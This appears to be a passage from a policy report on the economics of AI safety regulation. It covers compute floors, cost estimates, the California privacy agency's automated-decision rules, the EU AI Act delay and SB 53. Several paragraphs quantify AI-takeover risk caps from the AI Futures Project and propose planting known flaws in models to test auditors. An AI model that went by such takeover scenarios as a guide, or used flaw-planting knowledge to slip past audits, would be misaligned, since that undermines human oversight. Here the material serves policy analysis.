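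The post doesn't give the cost in money or say who would bear it, but its numbers are enough to start working that out. If labs now use 45% of their computing power for customers, as in Li Gan's model, raising that to 70% would let them offer 56% more service from the same chips, and they would have to cut prices to sell it.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in labs' revenue from customers |
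|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20% | +25% |
| −1 | −36% | None |
| −0.5 | −59% | −36% |

In every row, customers gain at first but lose later, when better models arrive late. Whether the labs lose revenue at first depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

The 70% floor may not be enough by itself to slow development, although the post also suggests that it would be. A lab with 100,000 chips could merge with a cloud company that runs 300,000 for outside customers. The merged company would serve customers with 75% of its chips and could legally use all of the lab's own chips for research. The 25% floor for safety research closes most of this gap, because the merged company would have to use 100,000 chips for that research.

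| Proposal | Compliance cost | Companies' responses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Acknowledged, no figure | Moving abroad, influencing regulators | Small developers may need subsidies |
| Belfield | "A small fraction" | Smuggling, compute havens | Allies and companies, for the joint project |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | $92,759 per model, doubled for staff | Little, apart from possible lost sales | Labs |
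| AI Futures Project | No figure | Cheating on tests, stockpiling data, lobbying | Not covered |

The complaint is therefore about half right. The proposals discuss how companies might respond, but only one estimates a compliance cost, and none examines how costs would affect customers' prices or workers' pay. Most of the responses they predict are forms of evasion, and they rarely mention ordinary, lawful ones such as raising prices, merging or leaving safety work to a customer.

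Other writers in the same community have asked about costs directly. Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper, gave guidance on the 2024 study *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI*. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the "feasibility and desirability" of restraint as the hard questions. A report on pacing from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that slowing AI is not a decision to take lightly, because more advanced AI could speed up economic growth.

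Technical training may also have little to do with the gap. The only dollar figure came from a team at an AI company. Lawmakers, who have far more staff, passed California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models without a full impact assessment of either. A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would compare proposals by technically trained authors with proposals by everyone else. If a quarter of the first group and half of the second estimated costs, it would take about 60 proposals from each to detect the difference reliably.

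### Which explanations have evidence

Safety researchers often learn to look for the worst case, which is a sound habit in computer security because an attacker needs only one flaw. The four proposals show some signs of this habit, and it would explain why they predict evasion so much better than price changes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a pass-or-fail test to several possible futures, and the test doesn't account for cost. It finds that all but one of these futures carry "an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm". The exception is a future in which governments build the means to halt dangerous AI and agree to use them.

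Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000. A $1 billion plan leaves a risk of 1.1 in 1,000, and a $50 billion plan leaves 0.9. The limit rules out the cheaper plan, so society pays another $49 billion to cut the risk by 0.2 in 1,000. That cut is worth $2 billion if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and $680 billion if the disaster is extinction, using the earlier value for American lives. The limit requires the extra spending in both cases, but the spending is worth it only for extinction.

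Setting a limit on risk also requires arithmetic. The AI Futures Project's preferred option caps the risk that each company may run. In its example, the average is roughly 1% a month, which is supposed to reduce the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The project estimates that a full-speed takeoff would take 18 months and that the United States could accept a delay of about a year. Over those 30 months, three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk would have a combined risk of about 60%. Keeping the total to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% per company.

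Some researchers may think the stakes are so large that costs hardly matter. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post wrote that the usual reasons for deregulating ordinary technologies "are not useful here", because building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is more careful. He told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

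Costs still matter when the stakes are large, because large stakes also raise the cost of delay. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast with Kokotajlo, GDP might double every year even under a slowdown. If a year's delay postponed the first doubling, Americans would lose about $31 trillion of output in that year alone. At the value of a life used earlier, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. It would clearly be worthwhile to someone who accepts the project's example, in which the risk falls by 35 points, but not to someone who expects a cut of half a point.

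The best-supported explanation, because authors give it themselves, is that the rules target a few rich companies. Belfield argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Anderljung and colleagues note that a threshold based on computing power tends to select developers who can afford to comply. This is a good reason not to spend months estimating the paperwork burden, but it doesn't justify leaving out delay, higher prices or the effects on companies that build on a frontier model.

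Distrust of industry's figures is a plausible reason, given that some of the published estimates discussed in earlier sections were ten times too high, but none of the four proposals gives it. Upadhyay and colleagues treat economic objections as a serious political obstacle. They think that worries about innovation defeated several safety measures, including California's 2024 bill, and they designed their own proposal to be cheap.

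A shortage of economists is just as hard to confirm, because there seems to be no published survey of skills or hiring that counts economists on AI governance teams. The 2023 paper has no cost estimate, even though the economist Anton Korinek was one of the six main authors among its 24. One case proves little, but it suggests that having an economist as an author isn't enough and that somebody also has to ask for an estimate.

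One underrated explanation is that many proposals are early drafts. The AI Futures Project says it spent "the better part of a week" on its August post. It published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which it calls a concrete proposal, on November 18. The August post left out more than economics. A commenter objected that it named no law that would let the government do what it proposed, and that agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a rule. The cost of a duty is hard to estimate before anyone has drafted it, but a range would still help.

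Leaving out who pays may also be a political mistake. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organizing against data centers, partly over water and electricity bills. People who worry about their bills will ask how a safety law would affect those bills.

### What economists leave out

Safety researchers can fairly reply that economists have neglected catastrophic risk. Several of the cost estimates in earlier sections, including Rinehart's totals for California and the trade association's figures on chip tariffs, leave out benefits entirely, so they can't show that a rule costs too much.

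The economist John Cochrane prefers competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions to preemptive regulation of AI. A reader replying to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* says Cochrane doesn't take existential risk seriously enough and may not have considered AI that pushes wages below what people need to live. The reader agrees that detailed regulation would probably work badly, and so wants an international pause, which requires less technical skill from governments. This is a respectable economic argument, because a crude rule can work better than a precise one that officials can't administer, but supporters of a pause have to justify its much larger costs.

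Economists can also be slow. The best study of Europe's data protection law appeared six years after the law took effect. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. If they are roughly right, a study with the same lag would describe a market that no longer exists. Some of the theory has a similar problem, since Acemoglu and Lensman's model breaks down once the growth rate reaches 4%.

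Tyler Cowen, another economist, reportedly said he would start listening when people worried about AI risk had shown in a top economics journal that the risk is real. This remark, which Impatient_Longtermist repeats second-hand, would leave a largely technical question to economics journals. Jones and others have since modeled AI catastrophes, so the charge that economists neglect the subject is out of date for part of the profession. But their models take the probability of disaster as an input, so they can't show that the risk is real, as Cowen wanted.

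### How to learn the economics

A researcher who knows some calculus and probability can learn the basics from an intermediate microeconomics textbook. Baselines and marginal cost should come first, because mistakes about them can reverse a conclusion and can be fixed without data. Incidence comes next, along with competition among a few large firms, and then discounting and the value of a statistical life. Statistics for cause and effect can wait, but anyone who cites a study of a past law needs to know enough to ask what the comparison group was.

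For an American proposal, the official text to read is the 2003 version of Circular A-4. The latest edition of the European Commission's toolbox is better for calculating compliance costs, and Britain's Green Book is better for weighting gains and losses by income.

Official guidance says less about why rules fail. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, give a short history of that literature, and three of the works they discuss make a good start:

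- Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* sorts regulatory programs by their purposes and the problems that keep recurring in them.
- George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* explains why a few companies with a lot at stake tend to have more influence than millions of customers with a little.
- Cass Sunstein's *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* argues that regulators have biases of their own and may overreact to vivid risks while neglecting others.

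The same paper describes the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government can still change a technology but doesn't know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, change is expensive. The paper's tool scores AI policies on five goals, such as national security and civil rights. Low cost isn't one of them, so the tool can't replace an impact assessment.

The best way to practice is to write a two-page impact assessment of one bill. That is enough space to answer the seven questions at the start of this report without leaving room to hide a weak number. A short bill that covers a handful of companies, such as SB 53, is a sensible choice. The table gives rough answers for the analog-model proposal, assuming twelve releases a year and a training cost of $1 billion for each original model.

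| Question | Sketch of an answer |
|---|---|
| Market failure | Rivals can copy safety knowledge, so each lab produces too little of it |
| Baseline | Meta already publishes open models, so the rule would add less there |
| Alternatives | Give vetted researchers access to the full model |
| Cost | 12 × $5 million = $60 million a year, plus lost sales |
| Companies' responses | Labs publish the smallest analog allowed |
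| Who pays | Labs at first, while outside researchers and small rivals get a free model |
| Last unit of stringency | Analogs of 5% instead of 0.5% cost $600 million a year, so they have to teach much more |

To cover its $60 million cost, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 6 in a million. That reduction seems small, but the rule could also raise the probability by more than that. The proposal's main claim is that safety fixes carry over from a small model to a large one, and if they do, methods of attack probably do too. A careful draft would put this risk near the top of page one.

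After finishing the assessment, the writer should vary each uncertain number within a reasonable range and see which ones reverse the conclusion. If none does, the assessment probably doesn't need an economist. It does need one if the result depends on how customers respond to a price, whether a company leaves the market, or what an earlier law caused. It also needs one if the rule covers thousands of different firms or if hostile lawyers will challenge the estimate. The economist should join while the proposal can still be changed, because after that they can only estimate what the design costs.

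If the result depends on how often a test finds a dangerous flaw, an economist can't supply that rate. The economic models of catastrophe described earlier assume a figure for how much risk safety work removes. Safety researchers are better placed than economists to measure it, for example by planting known flaws in AI models and counting how many the auditors find.

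## Where economic analysis changed an AI rule or proposal

Bringing in an economist early is worthwhile only if economic analysis can change a rule. Since 2024, lawmakers and regulators have narrowed or delayed three prominent AI rules after someone made an economic argument against the original version. This timing is weak evidence that the analysis caused the changes, because companies were lobbying at the same time, often with the same argument. Stronger evidence would be that officials cut the parts the analysis found expensive after seeing the figures.

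### California's rules on automated decisions

The November 2024 draft from California's privacy agency covered software that makes decisions about people or substantially helps humans make them. It also covered "extensive profiling", such as building profiles to target advertising, and the use of personal data to train certain AI systems.

In *Legislative Letter to CPPA* (2025), state legislators argued against the agency's proposal by quoting its own economic assessment, which estimated a first-year cost of $3.5 billion and 98,000 initial job losses. The same assessment predicted 233,000 new jobs by the tenth year.

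The board voted 5–0 in July 2025 to approve much narrower rules, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The rules on automated decisions now apply only when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The figures below come mostly from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The revised first-year costs are based on reductions that staff reported in May.

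| Official estimate | Original draft | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost of the whole package | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Businesses covered by the automated-decision rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| First-year cost of the automated-decision rules | $835 million | About $140 million |
| Ten-year benefits of the whole package | $186 billion | $282 billion |

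The estimated cost of the automated-decision rules fell by 83%, entirely because the agency now expects them to cover fewer businesses. It lowered the assumed share of businesses covered from an average of 58% to 10%. If the economists had started from their lowest scenario, 25%, the drop to 10% would have cut the estimate by 60%. The 10% is a judgment by the agency's staff, not a survey result.

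Some of the other savings appear only in the estimates. Staff had assumed that 10% to 50% of firms already used a recognized security framework, which shortens a cybersecurity audit by 30%. They now assume that every firm does, because existing law requires reasonable security. That change lowers the estimated hours per audit by 18% to 28%, about as much as the 25% they attribute to the lighter requirements. Phasing in the audits over three years also lowers first-year costs, mostly by postponing them.

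The benefits are harder to believe, because they rose by $96 billion even though the final rules require less and start later. The agency attributes the increase to reductions in cybercrime that accumulate over time. But the first estimate covered 2027 to 2036, and the second covered 2028 to 2037. Dropping the $1.5 billion for 2027 and adding the $111 billion for 2037 raises the total from $186 billion to about $295 billion, before any deduction for the slower start. The benefit in the final year grew by 67%, almost exactly the 66% yearly growth in cybercrime that Genest and Williams had identified as an arithmetic mistake. Most of the extra benefit therefore seems to come from extending a faulty forecast by one year.

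The comparison of alternatives has a similar problem. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists a less stringent option that would cost $7.8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for the rules themselves. The agency probably updated the estimate for its own rules but not the one for the alternative.

### Whether the cost estimate persuaded the board

There is some evidence that economic analysis changed an AI rule or proposal. In the transcript of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025) on May 1, staff said the board's earlier instructions were to "simplify and reduce costs where possible".

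The timing suggests that the economic analysis played a smaller role. The board already had the $3.5 billion estimate when it advanced the broad draft in November. On April 4 it chose what to narrow, and staff calculated the savings afterwards, with little time for detail. Cybersecurity audits were the largest expense, but the board made its deepest cuts to the automated-decision rules. The law requires yearly audits, so the board had less freedom to cut them.

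The transcript of the April meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025) shows that members worried mainly about lawsuits. Industry lawyers had argued that the draft compelled speech and went beyond what voters approved in 2020, when few people were thinking about AI. One member also wanted to know how the rules would affect people financially, but found the official figures useless. The member asked "what does that mean?" about the estimated effect on the state's output, which ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion.

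Political pressure was intense. Businesses and their representatives had written 90% of the comments on an early draft, according to LAist. Governor Newsom's letter warning of "substantial costs" became public three weeks after the April meeting, so it can't explain that day's decisions. But KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* quotes him as writing that his office had been raising the issue with staff for a year. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, blames the governor and industry lobbyists for weakening every version.

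The estimate probably gave opponents a useful number without showing the board what to cut. It was also lopsided, because the agency put a dollar value on only one benefit, reduced cybercrime, which it credited to the audits and risk assessments. The automated-decision rules therefore had a cost and no measured benefit, so any narrowing of them looked like an improvement by the agency's figures.

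The narrower definition also lets companies avoid the rules by putting a person in charge of the decision. A board member described a health insurer, outside the agency's jurisdiction, where one doctor had made 60,000 claim decisions in a month. That is about ten seconds each in a 160-hour month. The final rules require a reviewer to understand the software's output, consider other information and have the authority to change the decision. Such review costs money every year, and an estimate that counts only covered businesses would leave out that cost.

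### Europe's postponement of the high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applications, were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025), and Parliament and the Council adopted the change in June 2026. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The same law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

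The economic argument for the delay was that companies would have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how to do so were ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as a reason. A company that complies early may have to pay for compliance twice if the standard then requires something different.

The Commission said its whole digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also changes rules on data and cybersecurity, so that figure is not the saving from delaying the AI Act.

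For one company that needs a new quality management system, the CEPS estimates described earlier imply that a 16-month delay saves about €95,000 in maintenance. The company still has to pay €260,000 for setup, but paying it 16 months later saves only about €10,000 at a 3% discount rate. If a system built in 2026 had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of needing to be rebuilt, waiting would also avoid an expected waste of €104,000. A company that had already built its system saves much less, so the delay favors those that hadn't prepared. These figures exclude what applicants and borrowers lose during 16 months without the protections.

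The standards argument fits the change fairly well, because lawmakers moved the dates and kept the main duties. It doesn't fully explain why the dates are fixed, since they will apply even if the standards are late again. One government commenting on the European Commission's proposal supported fixed deadlines but wanted official guidance at least six months before the duties began.

To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* reports that the proposal also followed objections from major technology firms, which gain more time to seek further changes. But the missing standards were a real problem, and officials could have reached the same decision without the lobbying. Of the three cases, this is the one where an economic argument most plausibly made the difference, although the argument was about the order of events and needed no estimate of total cost.

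### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The third case is California's law on frontier developers. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, and the narrower SB 53 became law in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spend over $100 million on computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that have over $500 million in yearly revenue |
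| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its costs and legal risks would hurt startups and drive developers out of the state. Newsom's veto message relied more on another objection, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies. This would have worsened the problem described in the veto message, which suggests that the problem wasn't the decisive reason for the veto.

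The California expert report, which Newsom had commissioned, came out in June 2025, between the two bills. It drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were harmful long before the public did. Publishing such information is a relatively cheap remedy for that kind of market failure. The report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 includes all three.

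But the report doesn't account for the legislature's decision to remove audits from SB 53. It supported independent evaluation of developers' safety claims, and the July version of the bill still included audits. The report also advised caution about thresholds based on the size of the developer. Under the $500 million revenue test, a company that has raised $2 billion from investors but has no sales avoids the heaviest duties.

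The revenue threshold addresses the complaint about startups, so economic reasoning may have shaped it. Bargaining more likely explains why the audits and the shutdown duty were dropped, because no official analysis had estimated what either would cost developers. KQED notes that Newsom has a reputation for listening to industry, and legislators who had already seen one veto had good reason to send him a bill he would sign.

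### The economists' letter of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). More than half of the signatories were economists (SiliconANGLE, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, 2026).

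The letter is four sentences long, as Newsday points out. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such powerful AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people (quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

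That request leaves most policy questions open. A tax on automation, a safety audit and a larger budget for labor statistics would all fit it. The signatories don't say whether governments should slow AI down, how much any measure should cost or who should pay. This probably helped them collect names. *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied* (Hemmadi, 2026) lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke among the signatories, along with a co-founder of Anthropic and the finance chief of OpenAI. People with such different interests would be much less likely to agree on a licensing rule.

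According to Axios, the debate that followed the letter was less about whether AI matters for the economy than about how society should respond. The letter is easy to criticize on that point, because urgency alone can't help an official choose between two bills. It is mainly useful as evidence about economists' views, since it is now harder to claim that mainstream economists dismiss the possibility of radically more powerful AI. The letter can't support any particular safety rule.

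Korinek told Fortune that "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Uncertainty of that kind could be a reason to slow down, or to avoid writing detailed rules for a technology nobody can foresee, so it doesn't favor one policy by itself.

### How economists divide

Economists who accept that AI could be transformative still disagree about what to do first. Tyler Cowen argued in October 2026 for keeping rules light for now. John Cochrane also opposes preemptive regulation. The organizers of the July letter put more weight on understanding the economics, although they want guardrails too. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports early restraint, at least where a harmful technology would be hard to withdraw.

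These positions overlap more than they seem to. Acemoglu signed the letter, and a government can collect data whether its rules are light or strict. The main disagreement is over which mistake would be harder to undo.

In a hypothetical case, a strict rule costs $6 billion a year, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $40 billion of harm a year. After one year, everyone learns whether the danger is real. The rule has an expected net gain of $2 billion in the first year (20% of $40 billion, minus $6 billion), so a government that can easily repeal it should start with it.

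Now suppose that an unnecessary rule might survive for another ten years and waste $60 billion. There is an 80% chance that the rule is unnecessary, so if *r* is the chance that it then survives, starting strict has an expected cost of

*0.8 × r × $60 billion*.

That cost exceeds the $2 billion gain once *r* is above about 4%. Light rules are then the better start.

The answer changes again if the harm could be permanent. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a year without the rule also carries a 5% chance of $1 trillion in irreversible damage. This adds $10 billion to the expected gain from acting early, so starting with the strict rule is better unless *r* is above 25%.

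A member of California's privacy board argued for light rules, saying it is "a lot easier to dial things up" later than to dial them back down. The evidence from AI so far doesn't support this very well. California narrowed its draft within nine months, and the EU postponed duties that were already law. Both changes came before the duties applied, though, and a rule may be harder to remove once companies have paid to comply and an agency has hired staff to enforce it. The French labor laws described earlier have lasted for decades despite their measured costs.

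People who favor early restraint have to show that the harm would be permanent. Permanent harm is plausible from a pathogen designed with AI or from a model whose weights anyone can download. It is much less plausible from a biased hiring tool, which a company can switch off, although the applicants it rejected may never get those jobs. An economist could therefore consistently want strict rules for risks like pathogens and downloadable models, and light rules for risks like biased hiring tools.

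### Which way the economics pushed

All three changes narrowed or delayed a rule, even though several of the economic models described earlier support some restriction. One reason is that officials usually have a figure for costs but not for benefits. California's automated-decision rules are the clearest example. Even without measuring the benefit, the agency could have made the comparison fairer by stating the cost per resident. The original cost of $835 million was about $21 for each of the state's 39 million residents, and the revised cost is less than $4 each. The board could then have asked whether a right to an explanation and an opt-out was worth that much to an average resident, and a survey could have helped to answer that.

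The three cases also give a biased picture, because they are all rules that officials weakened. A proposal that became stricter after economic analysis would be important counterevidence.

Economic analysis strengthened the case for safety policy most when it identified a market failure and a cheap remedy. The argument that developers know more than the public about their models' dangers helped revive frontier AI regulation in California after a veto. Economic models of supply chains and races between developers add reasons to regulate the developers of general-purpose AI and to apply the same rule to all of them, but these models haven't influenced any law as much so far.

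Economic analysis most weakened the case for broad duties on ordinary businesses. A rule that covers 52,326 firms is expensive even if each one spends only a few thousand dollars, and many of those firms pose little risk. For rules that cover only a handful of frontier developers, the serious economic objection is delay, and SB 53's publication and incident-reporting duties should add little of it.
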